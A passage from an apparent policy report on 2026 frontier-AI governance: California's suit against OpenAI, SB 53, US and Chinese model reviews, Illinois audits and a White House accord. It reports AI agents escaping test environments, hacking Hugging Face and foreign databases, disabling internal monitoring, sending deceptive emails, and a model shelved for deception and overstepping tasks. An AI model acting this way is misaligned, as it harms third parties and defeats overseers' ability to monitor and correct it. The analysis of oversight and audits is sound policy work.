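In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of the month, his office announced that he had served an investigative subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco.

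*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two laws on its title page, neither of them SB 53. One, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other, the state's public nuisance law, dates from 1872 and lets officials act against conduct that harms a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without proper containment is a nuisance because it threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

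The complaint mainly claims that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also describes other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into foreign government databases that held health information, and one attack on OpenAI's own systems.

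The deception claim is closer to SB 53's central idea. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its tests constantly and ran them in secure environments, but did not follow its internal policies. He also noted an October disclosure in which OpenAI said it had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such conduct may fit the fourth kind of critical safety incident much better than the July attack did, because it did not depend on a hacking test. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because those reports are confidential.

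OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI's critics can reply that nobody knows how its record compares, because no company has to report most of these incidents.

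The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

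The older laws have smaller fines than SB 53 but stronger remedies. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation against each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. For a rich company that tests hacking models, a court order on how to run those tests would matter far more than a fine.

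The lawsuit shows that general law can apply to an incident that a specialised AI law missed. But Bonta filed the case four months after the attack, and the trial could take years. The state also had to investigate to learn how many times OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A broader reporting duty would have given it much of that information as the incidents happened.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

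On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, which it had not supported until Newsom signed it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

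OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls. This would close an important gap, because much of SB 53 is about deployment and July's danger arose before deployment.

But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". That definition fits the Hugging Face hack almost perfectly but fits other cases less well. A day before OpenAI admitted its role in the hack, it disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted something on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That escape might not count, because the model may not have compromised anyone's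 confidential information. An agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring might not count either, because OpenAI is not a third party. The amendment would replace a definition that was too narrow to cover what happened in July, but the new definition could still exclude future incidents.

The Next Web reported sceptical reactions. Calvin welcomed the idea that a model can be dangerous before release, but found OpenAI's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny" given how the company had behaved at the time. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. A more cynical reading is that OpenAI gained publicity for how powerful its unreleased models were. Even if all of this is true, it does not make the proposal a bad one. OpenAI had also backed stronger versions of the law in New York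 and Illinois by then.

The request arrived in the last days of California's legislative session, leaving very little time to pass it. By December legislators had a more ambitious idea, a bill that would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill would restore and strengthen the outside checking that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025, because an auditor working in the building could learn of an escape without waiting for a report.

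### Vague promises and narrow definitions

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because the rules were abstract. SB 53's general duty to follow a framework applied to the new model immediately, as its supporters had hoped, but the result depended on an unclear sentence that OpenAI both wrote and interpreted. More detail would have helped, but the legislature could not sensibly have supplied it, because that would have meant predicting which combinations of hacking skill and autonomy were dangerous. An official with the power to settle the sentence's meaning before release would have been more useful, since without one OpenAI's reading prevailed by default.

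The missing reports came from the opposite problem, definitions that were too specific. The legislature wrote death, injury and $1 billion into them, which excluded an incident that matched the law's purpose. It makes sense to set a much lower threshold for confidential reports to the government. High thresholds spare companies from reporting trivial faults and officials from reading about them, but reporting a harmless escape takes a developer only a few hours, and leaving such escapes out can hide dozens of warnings.

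This complicates the advice of Schuett and colleagues that reporting rules can be quite specific. Specific rules work well for facts such as training compute, which a company can put on a form. They work less well for incidents, because the most useful reports are about things that regulators did not know could happen. A better rule would list some incidents that developers must always report, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and add a general duty to report anything comparably serious. Companies would argue about what "comparably serious" meant, as they may in Europe about whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing, but the regulator would at least know that something had happened.

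SB 53 also fails in a different way, by letting companies rewrite their frameworks. The law is already clear about how a company may change its promises, so clearer wording would not stop the company from weakening them. Only a minimum standard, set by law or by a regulator, could prevent that.

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as an important first step, and they also think California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Department of Technology's yearly review is meant to keep the law current, but it is required to cover only the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," not the definition of "critical safety incident."

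## Government review before release in the United States and China

SB 53 and the EU's code of practice leave the first judgement about a model to the company that built it. A government can instead examine each model itself before release, as drug regulators do with new medicines. Since June 2026 the United States has had a voluntary system in which officials test the strongest models, mainly for hacking ability. China has required a security assessment of public chatbots since 2023, mainly to control what they write.

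### From voluntary tests to a shelved order

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes a precedent from 2023, when the Biden White House secured promises from leading developers to test their models before release. A small office in the Commerce Department then arranged to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the department signed further testing agreements with developers in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases under these agreements, but that their reviews could influence how and when a model came out.

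After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House drafted an executive order to make this testing more formal. The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before anyone else outside the company. It expressly ruled out licensing, although some officials had called the idea an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

President Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called that morning to object. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he didn't want anything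 to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that at least two of the companies that would have faced the reviews, Anthropic and OpenAI, had supported them.

The objectors feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, accepted that a 90-day delay was a real drawback and that CAISI might not have enough staff for the reviews. But they argued that without an order the government would still get access to models, through informal channels and on terms that varied from case to case. Events in June proved them largely right, although Trump had signed an order by then.

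### The June order

Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The main change was a shorter review window of up to 30 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to write a classified set of hacking tests and design a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

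Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to selected customers on 1 October. It can first ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, consults other officials and then decides, using a threshold based on the classified tests. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access from 1 September. The developer and the government then choose the "trusted partners" who get it early, such as companies that run power grids. The developer may refuse at any stage, because the order says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

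The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release, as news reports often say. Partners can get a model much earlier than the public. Anthropic's partners got Mythos on 7 April, so under this timetable officials could have had it from 8 March, more than two weeks before the leak that revealed it to the public.

Putting the NSA in charge makes some sense, because it employs many of the government's best hackers. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but only once it has a model.

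Senators disagreed about whether voluntary testing was enough. Mark Warner, a Democrat, supported giving the NSA the leading role. Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, said the executive order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House denied it was overseeing AI models, saying that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

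### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Three weeks after the order, before the tests or the framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. A source told Axios that the offices intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

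The results of OpenAI's own tests were more mixed. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing benchmark while using about a third as many output tokens. It also found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI therefore placed the model below its "critical" level for cybersecurity, but acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use it.

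On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI gave a milder account to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, saying that it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

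OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited release. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His comments are some evidence that the review improved the product, but as chief executive he has good reason to compliment officials whose goodwill he will need for the next model. Without a published account of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether testers found a serious weakness.

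Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing belonged entirely to the companies.

The official was right as a matter of law. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is surely right that OpenAI noticed. Fear doesn't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's withdrawal. Still, a company is not entirely free to refuse a request from a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products.

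Critics from several political camps thought the arrangement already amounted to licensing. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the country had operated under an "informal" licensing regime, without consistent rules, since Mythos. Sacks complained that restricting access to American models undercut Trump's strategy for beating China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI said government control over access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

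The government's treatment of Anthropic was even harder to predict. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks making sure that Anthropic's Fable model had "alignment" with American interests. He might have meant the model's safeguards or something more political. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

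### Choosing who gets access

In July the dispute moved from when companies could release models to who could use them first. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners receiving their cybersecurity models, along with the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026) reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would centralise these decisions and require companies to get government approval before bringing partners into a launch.

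The June order says developers and officials will "collaborate" to select partners. If CNBC's sources are right, Gold Eagle goes further and gives the government a veto. Officials may know which water companies are most exposed to attack, so their advice could be useful. But early access to a strong model is a commercial advantage, and a bank denied it might never learn which official objected or why.

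### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, the White House showed its framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. It did not plan to publish the framework and had not done so by 10 September, CBS News reported. The details that follow come from anonymous sources.

The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Several officials from different agencies review the models and, according to Axios, asked companies to submit them as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get. But by then the developer has spent most of the model's budget and probably has a launch date, so officials who find a problem will be under pressure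 to accept a quick fix.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If that interpretation is correct, the review restricts internal deployment more directly than the EU's code or SB 53 does, though only for up to 30 days and only for companies that agree to it.

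The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open models did not yet match the leading American ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The government may therefore have chosen to focus on the most dangerous systems. But the exemption covers models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese companies that worry Washington most. Smaller American developers are also unhappy, some because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

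Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies could read would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more burdensome than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews in public and has co-sponsored a bill to set that up.

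There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because they could help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, since publishing a definition of "state-of-the-art", an appeals procedure or a list of deadlines wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

### Who tests first, and for whom

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. It wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Politico report summarised in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A government has a legitimate interest in fixing its own weaknesses before others learn of them. But Britain's AISI had produced the best independent evidence on Mythos, and delaying its tests leaves a second team less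 time to find what the first missed.

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (AP/ABC News, 2026). This comparison understates what the United States can do because it leaves out the NSA's classified testing. CAISI has had an unusually unstable year. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has also run it since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing test results.

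By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the new name did not mean the centre now studied only machines smarter than people.

The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who run the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In November, two former officials told the AP that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

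Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but if the centre keeps its reports secret, outsiders would probably not find out.

### China's filing system

China's review is compulsory and covers many more products. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any popular chatbot, must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC.

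The company first tests its own model and writes up the results. It sends them to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials put their own questions to the model before the application goes to the national regulator. This "filing" is in practice a licence, because a company cannot open the service to the public until the regulator accepts it. Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after getting approval.

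A technical committee published the detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
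- Five are commercial, including infringement of intellectual property and leaks of trade secrets.
- Seven concern individuals' rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where accuracy is especially important, such as medical advice.

A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. It also builds two smaller sets, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

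| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |

These pass marks suit a regulator who cares about what ordinary users usually see, but they would suit a hacking or weapons test much less well. If a model barely passes the main test, one answer in ten is unacceptable, and someone who asks 20 such questions has an 88% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). That may be tolerable for political insults, but a criminal may need only one good answer about how to hack into a hospital's computers.

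The 2024 text did mention such dangers. It told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass marks for these dangers. A governance framework that Chinese authorities backed in September 2025 discussed loss of control and weapons at greater length, but its guidance was voluntary.

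The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and just over 600 by early November 2025. This works out to about 20 a month in 2024 and 30 a month in 2025. The CAC has handled far more applications than CAISI, although many involved models well behind the frontier. Products that only call an accepted model can use a lighter registration with a provincial office.

China treats open-weight models differently than the American framework does. The 2023 measures apply to public services, so a laboratory that only posts its weights for download probably doesn't need to file. If another company builds a chatbot on those weights, that chatbot does need approval, and under the 2024 text, companies were to build only on models the CAC had already accepted. These rules give the regulator control over popular products in China but don't stop a criminal from running the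 weights on a private computer, there or abroad.

### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, if the developer agrees | When a company applies to open a public service |
| Speed | 13 days between limited and public release for GPT-5.6 | Often months |
| What developers know beforehand | Very little, because the tests and framework are secret | The risks and pass marks, but not the officials' own questions |
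| Risks nobody has listed | Possibly covered by "national security risks" | Covered on paper by catch-all clauses, without specific tests |
| Open-weight models | Excluded | Reviewed when someone builds a public service on them |

Neither country learns about a new model as early as the European Union can. In the earlier example of a model that launches on day 160, the Commission should hear about the training run by day 14. If the developer had no partner stage, American reviewers would get access on day 130 at the earliest, though they could test the model itself. The Chinese regulator may hear later still, or never if the company uses the model only for research or internally.

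The American review of GPT-5.6 was fast, partly because OpenAI had shown officials the model before the limited release and sent its own experts to help. A small company that officials don't know might wait much longer. Chinese developers have clearer published targets, but they still have to do some guessing. An employee of a leading Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed its first review for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked others in the industry what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months.

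The American system's vagueness helps it deal with unexpected dangers. If testers found that a model was alarmingly good at designing biological viruses, officials could call it a national security risk without amending anything. But the June order provides only for tests of hacking, so testers might not look for that ability. China's list has catch-all clauses, such as one for any other content the law prohibits, but these mostly concern what a chatbot writes, so a chatbot could pass every Chinese test and still be excellent at breaking into computers.

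A powerful Chinese open-weight model could therefore be released worldwide without either government having to examine its hacking capabilities first. American testers can examine such a model after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but by then nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Whether review solves the pacing problem

Reviewing models case by case solves part of the problem. The administration responded to GPT-5.6 within weeks and without a new statute, and officials knew something about the model before the public did. A testing team that discovers a new danger can write a test for it in weeks, while the EU took a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on a chapter about general-purpose models.

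But testers now have to keep up with releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if each review takes 30 days, testers will be reviewing two models at a time, on average. Under the 90-day window in the May draft, they would have been reviewing six. Testers also have to update their methods as models improve, and decide how many tokens to allow and which tools to provide.

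Good testing is also expensive. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, or the equivalent, to run automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget, for one part of testing one model family. CAISI could use the developer's results instead of repeating the work, but it would then depend on the company's process again.

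Testing can be dangerous. In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub. If governments do more testing, they will need to contain the models carefully, which California accuses OpenAI of failing to do.

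Release is also a poor time to conduct the only check on a model. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI had not released. Even if the government was right that the public version of GPT-5.6 was safe enough, a review limited to nearly finished products would have missed the unreleased model.

Finally, the two governments have different powers to act on a bad test result. China's regulator can refuse to let a service open, but mostly over risks that have little to do with hacking or loss of control. American officials can test for hacking, but the June order gives them no power to stop a release. If a company ignored their request to wait, officials would have to allow the launch or use another law, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic.

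## Outside audits of developers in Illinois and under the White House Accord

An audit examines the company that develops the models, unlike the American review of GPT-5.6, which examined one model shortly before its launch. Auditors read test records, question staff and check how a developer handled its models over a whole year, including models it never released. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires such audits every year from 2028, and in September six companies promised in an accord with President Trump to hire outside auditors.

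### Following the plan, or having a good one

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan, which ARI calls "compliance assurance", or judge whether the plan was good enough, which it calls "adequacy assurance". ARI's proposed federal law might eventually let private firms do compliance assurance, but never adequacy assurance, because how much safety is enough is a policy decision.

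Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run every hacking test on computers cut off from the internet. It runs 10,000 tests in a year, and an auditor checks the network settings for a random sample of them. If any test in the sample ran with an open connection, the developer broke its promise, even if nothing escaped. The auditor needs a large sample to catch rare violations. If 1% of all the tests had an open connection, a sample of 60 would have only a 45% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance.

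If the company isolated every test and read its alerts every Monday, it would pass the compliance audit, but an auditor judging adequacy should still fail the plan. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, so a similar attack could begin on a Tuesday and end before anyone read an alert. The company might reply that isolated tests don't need round-the-clock monitoring. Someone would then have to decide who is right, using a standard other than the company's own plan.

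ARI wants examiners to test the models as well as read the records, though only the records can show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the state was the third to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and went further than both by requiring audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, but large developers don't have to publish and follow a safety framework until 2028. The audit duty begins at the same time, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to check.

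SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same companies as California's SB 53. Each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no licence or approval from the state. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. An accounting firm that had worked with a few such experts could probably qualify.

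The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks and disclosures. An auditor would check, for example, whether the company followed its framework and published a proper report with each new frontier model. But the law, like California's, only requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, so the plan to read alerts on Mondays would pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers in charge have real authority. A bold auditor could use that part of the report to criticise a weak plan, but the company wouldn't have to change the plan.

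The audit could also miss important models, because the framework only has to cover models above the compute threshold, and most Claude models released in 2026 were below it.

Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published in redacted form. The company may make them work on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down. These limits are a sensible protection against theft, but an auditor who can't keep a copy of a record will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes.

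Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. A company could legitimately hide from the public an auditor's finding that a test environment has a serious vulnerability. Officials can ask to see the report, but the law allows redactions in their copy too. Legislators apparently expected officials to hold some unredacted reports, because they exempted such reports from public records requests, but they didn't clearly require companies to provide them.

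A bad audit has no automatic consequences. A company can be fined for skipping the audit or for breaking its own framework, and the auditor's report would be useful evidence that it broke the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so if the attorney general proved twelve violations, the fines could reach $34 million. The law does not let the state suspend a model over an auditor's findings.

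### New York's faster incident reports

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't require an annual audit. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

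Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe it has happened. California allows 15 days. If someone stole a model's weights and people were hurt, the shorter deadline would give the authorities more time to act.

The Illinois law would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, because it copies California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its definitions also closely follow those in New York's amended act, so New York's act probably has the same gap.

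Illinois's audits could partly fill this gap. A developer's framework must cover models that get around oversight inside the company, so an auditor would have a reason to read the logs of internal tests. A competent auditor with OpenAI's logs should have noticed the dozens of escapes that California alleges. But the state might not find out until a year later.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's code of practice, are not on the list.

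The accord runs to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of protection:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
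- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The first item is broader than any of the state laws' incident rules. It applies during training and doesn't require a victim, so it covers what happened at OpenAI in July.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce by that date how they plan to put the controls in place. They promised to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says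 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| | Illinois's SB 315 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 | Not required | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | – | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who receives the result | The company, then the state and the public in redacted form | – | The board committee |
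| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million for a first violation | None |

### Auditors before standards

The companies therefore plan to hire their auditors up to a month before they have standards to audit against. The auditors could use that time to record which controls already exist, so that a company couldn't later exaggerate how much it had improved. They could also identify which draft standards can be checked. For example, an auditor can easily check a promise to log every outside connection from a test computer and keep the logs for a year, but can't audit a promise to "prevent unexpected access".

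But an auditor that helps write a standard will later have to judge its own work. A firm that approved weekly alert reviews in January is unlikely to call them reckless in June. A company might also hire an accounting firm in December and discover in January that checking its own standards requires experts in hacking. Or it might write standards that it knows its auditor can't check well.

Who writes the standards matters more than the order of the deadlines. If each company sets its own minimum, a clean report for one and a bad report for another may mean only that the second held itself to a higher standard. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices. If they produce a common minimum, the public could compare the audits, though the industry would still have written that minimum for itself.

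### What a voluntary accord can enforce

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Even Amodei, who signed it, said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law later.

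The government can still pressure companies. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies remember that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June. But this pressure depends on what officials happen to want, so a company can't know in advance which failures they will punish.

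Existing law could also help enforce the accord. A company that publicly claims to follow it and doesn't could face a deception claim, like the one California has brought against OpenAI over its assurances about testing. The board committee may also help, because shareholders can sometimes sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, and directors would find it hard to claim they didn't know about an auditor's written report. Both kinds of lawsuit work best against a company that hires an auditor and then ignores the findings. A company that never hired an auditor, without disclosing it, would probably not be breaking any law, even though it would be breaking a promise to the president.

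### Two episodes at OpenAI

The accord relies heavily on companies' internal checks, and OpenAI's experience that autumn gave evidence both for and against them. On 28 September, the day before the signing, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

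This is good evidence that internal checks can work. OpenAI found the problem before customers did and gave up a planned launch, which must have cost it money. It later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

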